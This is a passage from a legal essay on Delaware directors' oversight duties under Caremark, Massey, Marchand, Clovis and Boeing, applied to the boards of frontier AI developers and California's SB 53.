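
### Why expected profit is no defense

Delaware lets people form corporations only to conduct lawful business. Directors may seek profit in many ways, but only legal ones. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," Strine wrote. He concluded that directors who knowingly cause the company to seek profit by breaking the law are disloyal to it. If they think a law is foolish, they can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

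The business judgment rule does not protect directors who choose to break the law for profit, because whether to obey a statute is not a business decision. The rule also presumes good faith, and under *Disney* a director who intends to violate positive law does not act in good faith. Exculpation is unavailable for the same reason.

Suppose a frontier developer could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before completing a step that California's SB 53 requires. The statute caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so the release looks profitable even if the state is certain to find out. A written cost-benefit analysis would help the directors in a case like *Citigroup* by showing that they had thought about the decision, but here it would help the stockholders by showing that the directors knew about the legal duty and decided to ignore it.

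Some scholars disagree with this account of loyalty. Strine cites an article by the law professor Melvin Eisenberg, who argued that a director can knowingly have the company act illegally and still be loyal to it. If loyalty only means serving the company's financial interests, Eisenberg has a point, because some violations are profitable. Strine answers that Delaware never gave corporations permission to pursue profit by breaking the law.

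Strine's approach also deals better with harm to outsiders than *Citigroup* does. He observed that mine safety laws exist to protect miners, not Massey's stockholders, and to counter companies' incentive to profit by leaving others to bear the harm. If a statute forbids risking other people's lives, directors cannot defend taking that risk by showing that it was likely to benefit stockholders.

The stockholders still have to show that the company lost something. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster (2024) wrote in *In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation* that a corporation can recover from the people who knowingly caused it to violate the law and suffer harm. If nobody discovers the violation, the company may have no loss to recover. These suits tend to follow a large fine or settlement.

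### Which laws count

*Massey* involved federal and West Virginia mine safety rules and federal environmental law. Foreign law can also count, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Oklahoma Firefighters Pension & Retirement System v. Corbat* (2017) suggests. A borrower had used fake invoices to defraud Citigroup's Mexican bank, Banamex, of $400 million, and Mexico's banking regulator fined Banamex $2.5 million for weak controls. Vice Chancellor Glasscock thought the $400 million loss looked like a business risk that had turned out badly. A claim over the fine would have been a more traditional oversight claim, but the stockholders had not identified any Mexican law that Banamex broke.

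*Fox* extends the principle to judge-made law. After the 2020 presidential election, Fox News broadcast false claims that two voting technology companies, Dominion and Smartmatic, had helped steal it. Fox paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit. Fox's stockholders alleged that the company's leaders knew the broadcasts were defamatory and continued them to win back viewers. Laster ruled that Rupert Murdoch, who controlled Fox, faced a substantial risk of liability for deciding in bad faith to have the company violate the law, even though that law was defamation, not a regulatory statute.

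Stockholders of an AI developer could cite *Fox* if a model caused harm that no safety statute addressed. They would have more trouble if the developer had merely been negligent. Dominion had to prove that Fox knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, whereas negligence depends on which precautions were reasonable, and a jury usually decides that after the accident. Directors who approved a release could therefore say they had no way of knowing it was unlawful.

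A company's voluntary promise can become positive law if a regulator writes it into a consent order, a settlement the regulator can enforce. The violation also has to be serious. Will (2024), in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, described deliberate lawbreaking of the *Massey* kind as meaningful violations of laws integral to the company's operations, not "trifling or technical" ones. A frontier developer that files a routine report two days late has broken the law, but on Will's account stockholders could hardly base a claim on that alone.

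### Trying to comply and failing

The main claim in *Corbat* concerned Citigroup's controls against money laundering. The stockholders said the directors had "sat like stones growing moss". In July 2010, a federal regulator ordered Citigroup's main banking subsidiary to improve those controls. Regulators followed with consent orders in April 2012, August 2012 and March 2013. The August order was against Banamex USA, a smaller subsidiary with branches along the Mexican border. Between February 2013 and April 2015, Citigroup's own auditors issued 22 reports warning of weak controls there. Regulators eventually imposed a $140 million fine.

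Glasscock agreed that directors who consciously did nothing after such warnings would be acting in bad faith. But the board minutes and reports that the stockholders relied on showed that the directors had acted. By April 2012 the board had heard that the bank had reached 28 of the 35 milestones set under the 2010 order. The company later hired outside lawyers to review Banamex USA and fired several employees, and directors questioned management about the problems. Glasscock wrote that the board might well have been negligent, and he compared the pace of its reforms to a tortoise's. He still dismissed the case because failed efforts to comply are not bad faith.

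He also dismissed claims over rigged exchange rates, even though Citigroup had paid $2.2 billion in fines and a subsidiary had pleaded guilty to an antitrust crime. A company's guilty plea does not establish what its directors knew. Regulators were pursuing American Express and another competitor over the same kind of credit card sales for which Citigroup was later fined, but, as in *Citigroup*, trouble at other companies was not a red flag. One developer's violation of a safety statute would therefore not put its competitors' directors on notice.

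The stockholders relied on two cases, against the directors of Allergan and Baxter. Allergan's board approved sales plans for Botox that the company could meet only by marketing the drug illegally for unapproved uses, and it kept approving them after the general counsel warned about the problem. The company pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid $375 million in criminal fines. Baxter, a medical device company, had agreed with the Food and Drug Administration to fix problems with its infusion pumps. Its directors allegedly stopped trying in 2008 and put the money into a newer pump, betting that it would replace the old ones before the agency noticed. Courts let both suits proceed past the demand stage, although the Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the Allergan decision on other grounds. Glasscock read each complaint as alleging a decision to break the law, and he found no such decision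 at Citigroup.

The difference between *Massey* and *Corbat* is less clear. Both boards had compliance committees, and both companies kept breaking the law after regulators had punished them. Glasscock emphasized Blankenship's open contempt for the regulators and the directors' failure to do anything substantial about it. Nobody at Citigroup had claimed to know better than the law, and the stockholders gave Glasscock no reason to think that the progress reports were a sham.

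The written record therefore matters a great deal. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a law firm's guide for directors, advises boards to have their minutes show that they discussed AI problems, asked questions and directed action. Critics could fairly object that this rewards boards for producing paperwork. *Massey* partly answers this objection, because having a safety committee did not protect directors who had apparently not changed the company's actual policy.

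### Disagreeing with the regulator

Unlike *Corbat*, *TransUnion* depended on a dispute about what the law required. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, settled with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017 after the bureau found that the company had misled consumers about its credit scores and about cheap trials that turned into paid subscriptions. It agreed to pay a $3 million penalty and $13.9 million to consumers, and to change its advertisements and sign-up pages.

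TransUnion provided the money within days and made several of the changes quickly. It delayed others because its outside lawyer, a former enforcement lawyer at the bureau, advised that it could wait until the bureau said it did not object to the company's compliance plan. The general counsel relayed this advice to the board at least five times. The bureau never gave its view of the plan. In May 2019 it told TransUnion that the order did not depend on the bureau's approval and that the company might already have violated the order. The bureau sued in 2022, and a federal judge rejected TransUnion's argument that the order was unenforceable without that approval.

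Will dismissed the stockholders' suit anyway. The lawyer's advice did not have to be right, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. After May 2019 the board could no longer assume that the bureau agreed with the company, but the remaining disputes were small. They included whether TransUnion could tell customers that lenders "may not" use its scores when the order's wording was "not likely", and whether a heading could be in 19.63-point type instead of 24-point. Will accepted that the board knew the bureau's position and that TransUnion may have profited from the disputed practices. But "imperfect compliance is not bad faith," she wrote, and management was answering the bureau and fixing problems while the board followed its progress.

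Directors can therefore know that a regulator thinks the company is breaking the law, disagree, and still be acting in good faith. But the stakes in *TransUnion* were unusually low, and a judge might be less forgiving if a frontier developer and its regulator disagreed about whether the company had to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If the statute was ambiguous and competent lawyers supported the company's position, the directors would still have a good defense.

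Massey disputed its regulator's findings too. In 2009 it contested 34 percent of its alleged violations, compared with 27 percent across the industry. Companies are entitled to appeal, but Massey had already pleaded guilty to serious crimes and, in Strine's words, often "argued with the law itself". TransUnion disagreed about the meaning of particular terms while carrying out most of the order, whereas Blankenship complained that the government should not tell him how to run a safe mine.

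Directors of AI developers could easily come to trust their own judgment over a regulator's, as Blankenship did, because their engineers usually know far more about the models than any regulator does. The directors may even be right that a test the regulator demands is useless. They can argue that the statute does not require it, challenge the requirement in court, or ask the legislature to repeal it. But they cannot have the company skip a test that they know the law requires because they think they know better.

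A board that accepts that a practice is illegal must also stop it reasonably soon. Regions Bank paid $191 million to settle with the same consumer bureau over unlawful overdraft fees, and a stockholder sued its directors to recover the money. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to dismiss the case in September 2025, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *Regions Financial Directors Must Face $191 Million Lawsuit* (2025), the directors allegedly tolerated the fees while they looked for revenue to replace them, and ignored warnings, including a whistleblower's complaint. The case went ahead even though the board had hired a law firm to investigate. TransUnion's board thought the company was largely complying, whereas the Regions directors allegedly let an illegal practice continue because ending it would cost money.

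### The suit against Meta's directors

In 2012 Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to a consent order with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that barred it from sharing personal data without users' consent. Six years later the public learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. Facebook paid the FTC a $5 billion penalty. Stockholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers to recover the penalty and other costs. According to Michigan Public (2025), they alleged that the company had repeatedly violated the order, including by selling user data to commercial partners and removing required disclosures from its privacy settings. They also claimed that the board had overpaid the FTC to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability, and that he had traded on inside information.

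Laster refused to dismiss the suit in May 2023. According to News4Jax's *Delaware judge refuses to dismiss Facebook shareholder suit over user data privacy* (2023), he said the complaint described directors who knew about the lawbreaking and "either affirmatively went along with it or consciously disregarded it". He called the alleged wrongdoing "truly colossal" in scale. At that stage he had to accept the stockholders' allegations as true, so he did not decide whether the directors had done any of this.

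Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, and that kind of control can make it easier for stockholders to sue. In the 2023 ruling, Laster concluded that Facebook's board could not be trusted to investigate because of alleged conflicts of interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Must Face Privacy Suit Over Cambridge Analytica* (2023). In *Fox*, the stockholders had to cast doubt on the impartiality of four of the eight directors. Murdoch was one, because Laster found that he faced a substantial risk of liability. The other three were his son and two directors with close, longstanding ties to him, so Laster did not have to decide whether they had acted in bad faith. Stockholders of an AI developer whose founder dominates the board might likewise need detailed evidence of bad faith only against the founder.

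The Meta trial, which was the first over a *Caremark* claim according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), began on July 16, 2025. The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. The defendants had denied all the allegations and said that Facebook had strong protections for user data and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the company.

The settlement terms became public in November 2025, and the court approved them by April 2026. Meta received $190 million, and its board agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that one of the stockholders called it the second-largest settlement of a derivative suit in Delaware's history. The stockholders had once sought $8 billion, however. Their lawyers planned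 to ask for up to 30 percent of the settlement plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta with as little as $128 million.

Insurers paid the whole amount. In *Massey*, Strine had warned that insurance might not cover directors if a court found they had knowingly done wrong. Meta's directors settled before the court could make such a finding.

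## Marchand v. Barnhill: the board that had no system for food safety

In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, go ahead because they had never set up a way to hear about food safety problems. They seem to have known nothing about the bacteria in the company's plants until it began recalling its products, whereas the directors of Massey, Regions and Facebook allegedly knew that their companies were breaking the law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell. Lawyers now use the phrase for a risk so central to a company's business that the board itself must try to monitor it.

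### The outbreak

Blue Bell, a Delaware corporation, made ice cream and a few related products such as frozen yogurt. In 2014 it sold them in 23 states and had annual revenue of more than $700 million. Paul Kruse, the third generation of his family to run the business, was its chief executive and, from 2014, its chairman. His cousin Greg Bridges oversaw its three plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama.

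Inspectors had been finding problems in those plants since 2009, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons at the Texas plant. The next year it cited ten violations at the same plant and noted a spider and its web near the ingredients. Alabama's health department found dripping ceilings, standing water and uncovered tanks. The company's own tests then began to detect listeria, bacteria that can cause a deadly infection, with five positive tests in 2013 and ten in 2014.

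The warnings were more mixed than that list suggests. In the lower court's ruling, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2018), Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights noted that Blue Bell had fixed some of the problems inspectors found and that two FDA inspections in Texas in 2012 found nothing significant. The 2013 listeria tests were on surfaces that did not touch food.

In February 2015 health officials in South Carolina found the dangerous species of listeria in Blue Bell ice cream, and on February 13 Texas officials told the company they had also found it. The board met on February 19 and did not discuss the listeria. Blue Bell began a limited recall four days later. On February 25 the directors heard that the FDA was working with Texas inspectors and that more information would follow. They held no emergency meetings and left the response to management, and a month later they passed a resolution expressing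 support for Kruse and his employees. By the time Blue Bell recalled all its products on April 20, three people in Kansas had died.

Blue Bell closed all its plants, laid off 37 percent of its 3,900 workers and nearly ran out of money. An investment fund rescued it with a $125 million credit line and bought a $100 million warrant to acquire 42 percent of the company. The fund also received a third of the votes on the board.

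### What the minutes left out

Before he sued, Jack Marchand, who owned 29 shares, used his statutory right to inspect the company's records and obtained the minutes of the board's monthly meetings from January 2014 onward. Kruse and Bridges had reported regularly on the plants, including new equipment, new employees and an oven overhaul. In late January an outside laboratory twice reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant, but that month's minutes do not mention it. In April the company had more positive listeria tests and three other bacterial counts far above the legal limit. The April minutes record that the board discussed plant operations "briefly" and heard about a good report from the state environmental regulator.

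In September Bridges told the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. Strine treated this as the board's only discussion of food safety before the recall, though Slights had also found an October remark that the company "scored well" on recent audits. On either account, the directors did not hear the bad news about food safety.

From the minutes and the rest of the complaint, Strine inferred that before the outbreak Blue Bell had:

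- no board committee that dealt with food safety,
- no protocol requiring management to send the board reports about it,
- no schedule for the board to consider it, such as every quarter or twice a year, and
- no regular discussion of it at board meetings.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to draw reasonable inferences in the stockholder's favor. Minutes that describe a new cold storage area but not listeria suggest that nobody raised listeria, even though directors may have discussed it without recording it. The same inference could hurt a board that discussed safety carefully but kept poor notes. Directors of an AI developer would be taking that risk if they discussed dangerous capabilities mainly in phone calls and chat messages. After leaving the bench, Strine (2024) wrote an essay urging boards to keep careful minutes.

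### The duty to try

Slights had dismissed the suit in September 2018. Federal and state rules required Blue Bell to have systems for monitoring its plants, and nobody alleged that it had failed to set them up. The company had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and an outside auditor, and its executives reported to the board on operations. Slights concluded that Marchand was really complaining that these controls had not worked well, which is not enough under *Caremark*.

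Less than three months earlier, Slights had allowed another suit over the same outbreak to proceed. Investors in the partnership that made the ice cream had sued its general partner, which had promised in a contract to use its "best efforts" to run the business properly. That standard resembles negligence, while an oversight claim requires bad faith.

Slights had dismissed the case by pointing to controls run by management. Strine reversed because the law requires a system that informs the board. Directors have wide discretion over the system's design, but they must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to create a reasonable one. Strine said the court was not judging after the fact whether a system had been effective. The complaint suggested that Blue Bell's directors had not tried to create one.

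The stockholder, Marchand, still had to allege bad faith, and he had no direct evidence of it, such as an email in which a director asked not to hear about listeria. Strine was willing to infer bad faith because the board had made no effort to stay informed about food safety, which was so important to the business. A board might innocently overlook a minor risk, but it is hard to believe that the directors of an ice cream company never thought about whether the ice cream was safe. The importance of the risk therefore helps to prove what the directors were thinking.

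This may be why McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) thought the idea of mission-critical compliance risk might be the decision's most significant clarification of *Caremark*. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) emphasized instead that the facts were unusual and that these claims remain very hard to win. Both are right, because a board can avoid Blue Bell's position quite easily. A committee that reviewed safety reports every quarter would probably defeat the same claim, even if the reports were poor.

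### Why inspections, manuals and management reports were not enough

Blue Bell's directors pointed out that regulators inspected the plants and that the company had to follow detailed safety rules. Strine replied that such routine rules are not usually directed at the board. Following them showed, at best, that management was meeting standard legal requirements "in a nominal way". The inspectors gave their findings to management, and nobody had to pass them on to the directors. *Caremark Liability for Regulatory Compliance Oversight* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) also takes the case to mean that extensive government regulation does not replace board oversight.

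The manuals had a similar weakness, since they contained instructions for employees on keeping the plants clean but did not show directors whether employees followed them. Strine listed a board's use of outside auditors among the things that usually defeat these claims, but Blue Bell's directors apparently heard only that the audits had gone well.

The directors also said that management regularly briefed them on operations, and Strine called this response "telling". Executives at any company will mention some operational issue at almost every board meeting. If that were enough, he wrote, *Caremark* would be "a chimera". Kruse and Bridges could decide what to mention, and they did not mention listeria. The boards that won earlier cases had committees, required reports or outside monitors, so the directors did not depend on executives to volunteer bad news.

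A frontier developer might test each model for months, publish a long safety report and give government evaluators early access. Under *Marchand*, none of that shows that the board has a reporting system. An evaluator might find that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the head of safety might be free to decide whether to tell the board. A rule that such findings must go to a board committee before the model is released would protect the directors better than more tests whose results they never see.

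The ruling also revived separate claims against Kruse and Bridges, who had received the warnings. A stockholder could sue them without first asking the board to do so because directors holding at least half of its votes might not be impartial. W.J. Rankin, a former chief financial officer who owed his career to the Kruse family, held the deciding vote. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him.

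### Danger to customers or breach of food-safety law?

Listeria in ice cream could kill Blue Bell's customers, and selling contaminated ice cream was illegal. Strine did not have to decide whether the danger or the law triggered the board's duty, because the case involved both. The answer would matter a great deal to a frontier developer whose model could cause mass casualties without the developer breaking any law.

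Several passages suggest that the danger was enough:

- Strine described the central issue as whether Blue Bell's only product was "safe to eat". The company could thrive only if customers trusted its ice cream.
- He applied the phrase "essential and mission critical" to food safety itself, not to food-safety law.
- He repeated *Caremark*'s broad description of what directors must monitor, which includes a company's "operational viability" and "financial performance" as well as its legal compliance.
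- He cited *Citigroup* as a case that failed because the bank had procedures for monitoring risk. He did not say that it failed because subprime losses were a business risk.

The last passage may be the most useful to stockholders. If the duty of oversight excluded business risk entirely, it would not matter whether Citigroup had a system for monitoring that risk.

Other passages point to the law:

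- Immediately after writing about ice cream that was safe to eat, Strine restated the point by calling food safety one of Blue Bell's "central compliance issues".
- He described the required system as one for monitoring a company's "central compliance risks".
- He inferred bad faith from a lack of effort on a "compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation".
- He devoted a separate part of the opinion to food regulation, including the federal requirement for a written safety plan and an analysis of possible hazards.

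Near the end, Strine called food safety the company's most central "consumer safety and legal compliance issue", which both sides can quote.

The legal reading fits the opinion better. When Strine explained in general terms which critical risks a board must monitor, he called them compliance risks. The danger to customers still matters on this reading. A board does not need a system for each of the hundreds of rules its company must follow, but food-safety rules were critical to Blue Bell because breaking them could kill customers and destroy the business.

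The court did not decide whether a board may ignore a deadly risk that no law covers, and nobody asked it to. A stockholder could reasonably argue that Strine wrote about compliance because food safety happened to be regulated, and that a board acts in bad faith if it never asks whether its main product might kill people, even if no law covers that risk.

Even that argument would not fit AI perfectly. Strine connected food safety to Blue Bell's ability to sell ice cream, and people stop buying ice cream that might poison them. Customers might keep paying for an AI model after a stranger used it to make a weapon, because the model would still write their code and answer their questions. The stockholder would then have to show that the danger threatened the developer in some other way, perhaps through lawsuits or a government shutdown. That should be possible for a large enough catastrophe,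 but the connection would be less obvious than the one between listeria and ice cream sales.

Law firms drew different lessons from the decision. Gibson Dunn (2019) thought its extreme facts would not apply to most mature corporations. Paul Hastings, in *Caremark Is Not a Chimera*, thought the court had left open which compliance risks are critical, and so assumed that critical risks must be compliance risks. Haas, Sotto and colleagues, in *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk*, thought the ruling had implications for data security, which was attracting attention from regulators, consumers and investors.

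Thompson Coburn's *Why Mission-Critical Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors* has a longer list, including pricing at retailers and inventory tracking at cannabis companies. Most of its examples involve legal duties, so it does not depart far from the legal reading. But it includes cybersecurity because a technology company can lose its users' trust after a security failure. That reasoning is close to what Strine wrote about ice cream, and it could apply to an AI model whether or not a statute did.

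How much a company depends on one product also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from AI models, so their directors would find it hard to call model safety a minor issue. Alphabet's directors could make that argument by pointing to its advertising business, but an issue can be critical to a company that sells more than one product. Strine relied on Blue Bell's dependence on ice cream, but he did not say that the duty applied only to companies that depend on one product.

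### Clovis: ignoring warnings about a drug trial

Slights applied *Marchand* less than four months after the Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in that case. The new case concerned Clovis Oncology, a drug company with no products on the market and no sales revenue. Its most promising drug was Roci, a lung cancer treatment that might compete in a market worth about $3 billion a year. AstraZeneca, a larger company, was developing a rival drug, Tagrisso.

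The protocol for Clovis's main trial of Roci adopted widely used rules for measuring whether tumors shrink. According to the complaint, those rules allowed the company to count a patient as responding only if a second scan confirmed the first. Clovis allegedly counted unconfirmed responses too. This let it tell investors that about 60 percent of patients responded to Roci, which made the drug look competitive with Tagrisso.

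The directors allegedly had plenty of chances to notice that Roci's reported response rate included unconfirmed results. In June 2014 management told them that the reported rate of 58 percent would improve as patients had their second and third scans, which implied that some responses were still unconfirmed. One later slide labeled Roci's rate "Unconfirmed", and another compared a Roci rate that mixed confirmed and unconfirmed responses with a confirmed rate for Tagrisso. In July 2015 every director signed a prospectus claiming a 60 percent response rate, and the company raised more than $316 million from investors. In November it disclosed that the confirmed rate might be as low as 28 percent. Its shares fell 70 percent, a loss of more than $1 billion in value, and the following May it gave up its application to sell the drug.

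In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Slights (2019) refused to dismiss the oversight claim. The claim looked hopeless under the first prong because a board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the directors reviewed the trial at every meeting. But under the second prong, the stockholders alleged that the directors saw management breaking the protocol and did nothing. Most of the directors had long experience with drug or health care companies, and the board had relied on the response rate to raise money. Slights thought it reasonable to infer that the directors understood the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed results.

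The Clovis Oncology suit was the first oversight claim to survive a motion to dismiss after *Marchand*, according to *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). A frontier developer's board could face a similar claim if its slides listed a safety test as incomplete while the company told a regulator the model had passed.

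*Clovis* clearly supports the legal reading of *Marchand*. Slights distinguished a board's oversight of business risk from that of compliance with positive law. He then read *Marchand* to require more rigorous oversight when "externally imposed regulations govern" a company's mission-critical operations. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020), whose law firm had defended most of the directors, noted in *In re Clovis* that this also affects what counts as a red flag. A warning has to be visible to a careful observer, and Slights expected such an observer to be watching the company's most important regulatory issues.

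*Clovis* also separates legal violations from physical danger more clearly than *Marchand* does. The complaint alleged that the board knew Roci could disturb patients' heart rhythms more often than the company admitted. Slights based his ruling on breaches of the trial protocol and the related FDA rules, not on that allegation, and the harm to Clovis was financial. A board can therefore face a mission-critical oversight claim without any allegation that the product killed someone.

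Slights did not rule out an oversight claim that involves no breach of law. He quoted an earlier ruling that oversight claims about ordinary business risks are "more difficult" to plead and prove.

Clovis allegedly broke a rule that was partly its own choice, since it could have picked a different way to measure tumors. But once it had agreed on the protocol with the FDA, the agency would not approve the drug unless the company followed it. A standard that a company chooses can therefore support an oversight claim if a regulatory process makes it binding. This could matter under California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write their own safety frameworks.

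### What happened to the two suits

Both judges ruled before any trial and accepted the complaints' allegations as true. Clovis's directors disputed that the FDA required confirmed responses at that stage of the clinical trial, and Slights said they might be able to prove they were right. He also warned that the stockholders would have trouble showing that poor oversight had caused the company's losses. Roci might not have worked, and if so, better oversight would have exposed the failure sooner but not saved the drug.

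Blue Bell's stockholders settled their suit for $60 million in 2020. That year the company also pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors for shipping contaminated ice cream and agreed to pay $19.35 million in criminal and civil penalties. The D&O Diary reported that Clovis had already settled a separate investor suit for $25 million in cash and $117 million in stock. Clovis filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. The oversight claims against the two companies' directors never reached trial, so no court decided whether either board had acted in bad faith.

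## Boeing: aircraft safety, regulators and the missing board reports

Blue Bell's directors heard almost nothing about listeria, and Boeing's stockholders alleged that their company's directors heard almost nothing about airplane safety until two of its airplanes had crashed and killed 346 people. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let an oversight claim against the directors go ahead under both prongs, even though the board had a committee that monitored risk and a federal agency had certified the airplane.

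### The two crashes

In August 2011 Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an older model refitted with larger engines, to compete with a fuel-efficient jet from Airbus. The new engines made the plane's nose tilt too far up in flight. Boeing's engineers could not correct this by changing the plane's shape, so they added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. A reading from a single external sensor could trigger MCAS, and such sensors often failed. In 2013 engineers proposed a way to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds, and its own analysis found that the failure could be catastrophic if they took more than ten.

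Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. In both crashes, MCAS had repeatedly forced the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, and it stayed grounded for 20 months. In 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.513 billion in penalties and compensation.

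Zurn took most of these facts from the stockholders' complaint, which she had to accept as true at that stage.

### What the board lacked

Zurn compared Boeing's board with Blue Bell's and thought the allegations "remarkably similar". She found that, as alleged:

- No board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but its charter did not mention safety, and it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX before the FAA grounded the plane.
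- The board had no schedule for discussing airplane safety and often met without mentioning it. Three people who attended the August 2011 meeting said no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety.
- Nobody required management to report on safety. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, sent the board a monthly business summary, and executives gave occasional presentations, mostly about production, deliveries and revenue.
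- Employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the board. Mid-level managers ran the company's internal Safety Review Board, which did not report to the directors.
- Management knew about serious defects and did not tell the board.

In the summer of 2018, an engineer at the 737 factory wrote to the program's manager that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane. When he later pointed out that the military had shut down operations over much less, the manager replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization", and the directors never heard about the exchange.

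The directors pointed to the audit committee, an annual review of the company's main risks, factory visits, and slides that called safety an "enduring value". Zurn thought these addressed safety only in passing. The annual review mostly covered production and finance. Muilenburg first added safety figures to his monthly report three days after the second crash, and those figures were for lost workdays and injuries among Boeing's own employees.

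Boeing's risk committee did not protect its directors as Citigroup's had, because the committee had never considered the risk that caused the loss. Similarly, an audit committee that never reviewed dangerous capabilities would probably do little to protect a frontier developer's directors, at least where the law regulates those capabilities.

Zurn inferred bad faith from these failures, as Strine had in *Marchand*, but thought she did not need the inference, because the directors' own words showed they knew the board should have been doing more. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins suggested to David Calhoun, the lead director, that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. Collins recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, where both men had been directors, had begun with product quality and safety. Calhoun later told newspapers that the board had met "very,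 very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes, but the complaint alleged that both statements were false.

The Medtronic comparison is good evidence that two directors knew what a careful board does. The rest of Collins's message is weaker evidence, because he wrote it after both crashes and said he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. A director who proposes a reform after a disaster is not necessarily admitting that he knew earlier that the board was neglecting its duty. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues draw the practical lesson in *Boeing* that a board should have its safety procedures in place before a crisis.

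### The first crash as a red flag

Boeing's stockholders argued both that the board had no reporting system and that it ignored warnings. Zurn did not decide whether they could combine the two prongs. She assumed that the board had a system, as the directors claimed, and still found that the directors had ignored the Lion Air crash. They could not have missed it, because newspapers around the world reported it.

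Planes crash for many reasons, including pilot error, so it was the reporting that followed that made this crash a warning about Boeing. On November 12, 2018, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from pilots and airlines, and Collins sent Muilenburg a summary the next day. Newspaper stories had not counted as red flags in *Citigroup* because they described the housing market as a whole, whereas these stories described a defect in Boeing's own plane and accused Boeing of hiding it.

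Muilenburg first wrote to the board about the crash on November 5, a week after it happened. He said the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. After the *Journal* story, he told the directors that its claims were "categorically false". The board first spoke as a group on November 23, in a phone call that Muilenburg had described as optional. At its two-day meeting in December, the board was mainly concerned with getting production back on schedule. It set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash, among other matters. In February 2019, two weeks before the second crash, it formally decided to delay any investigation of its own, at least until regulators had finished theirs.

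The directors did not know how bad the danger was, because management did not tell them what the FAA and Boeing had found. Soon after the first crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed it, and Boeing's own analysis supported that estimate.

Directors usually defeat a second-prong claim by showing that they responded in some way, as Citigroup's directors did in *Corbat* with their slow reforms. Boeing's directors listened to their chief executive, Muilenburg, and chose to wait for the investigators, which Zurn did not regard as even a failed attempt to deal with the problem. They treated the crash as a matter of public relations and legal exposure and accepted Muilenburg's assurances without testing them, while airlines kept flying the planes. An AI developer's board would take a similar risk if it left a model in service after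 a deadly incident because the chief executive blamed the user and a regulator was already investigating.

### Why FAA certification was not a defense

The directors argued that they had overseen safety by following the FAA's long review of the 737 MAX. Zurn rejected this for the reason Strine had given Blue Bell's directors, that a company's compliance with its regulator is not oversight by its board. Boeing's board followed the review to find out when the company could start selling the plane, not to ask whether the plane was safe.

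The certification was also poor evidence of safety. According to the complaint, the FAA often let Boeing regulate itself, and Boeing misled it about MCAS. Boeing gave the FAA a safety assessment in 2014 but did not update it in 2016, when it changed the software so that MCAS could activate at low speeds. That November, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, texted a colleague that he had "basically" lied to regulators, "unknowingly". The FAA left MCAS out of its final report in 2017, so American airlines' manuals did not explain it. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

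Nobody alleged that the directors knew at the time that Boeing's employees were misleading the FAA. But the directors had relied on the FAA to judge whether the plane was safe, so they were misled too.

### Safety, or safety in a regulated industry?

Zurn said rigorous oversight was required because airplane safety was "essential and mission critical" to Boeing and "externally regulated". For the second reason, she cited *Clovis* and a 2020 case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, which had allegedly broken laws meant to keep cancer drugs pure.

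Much of the opinion is about danger, however. In the sentence after those two reasons, Zurn named "the safety of its products that are widely distributed and used by consumers" as an example of what a board must rigorously oversee, and did not mention the law. She faulted the board for failing to monitor whether planes were safy, not whether Boeing followed particular FAA rules. The red flag was a crash, and she did not name a regulation that the directors should have recognized Boeing was breaking. She also quoted the AmerisourceBergen ruling on the suffering that poor oversight can cause among customers "or to the public at large". Stockholders of an AI developer could cite that passage if its model harmed bystanders.

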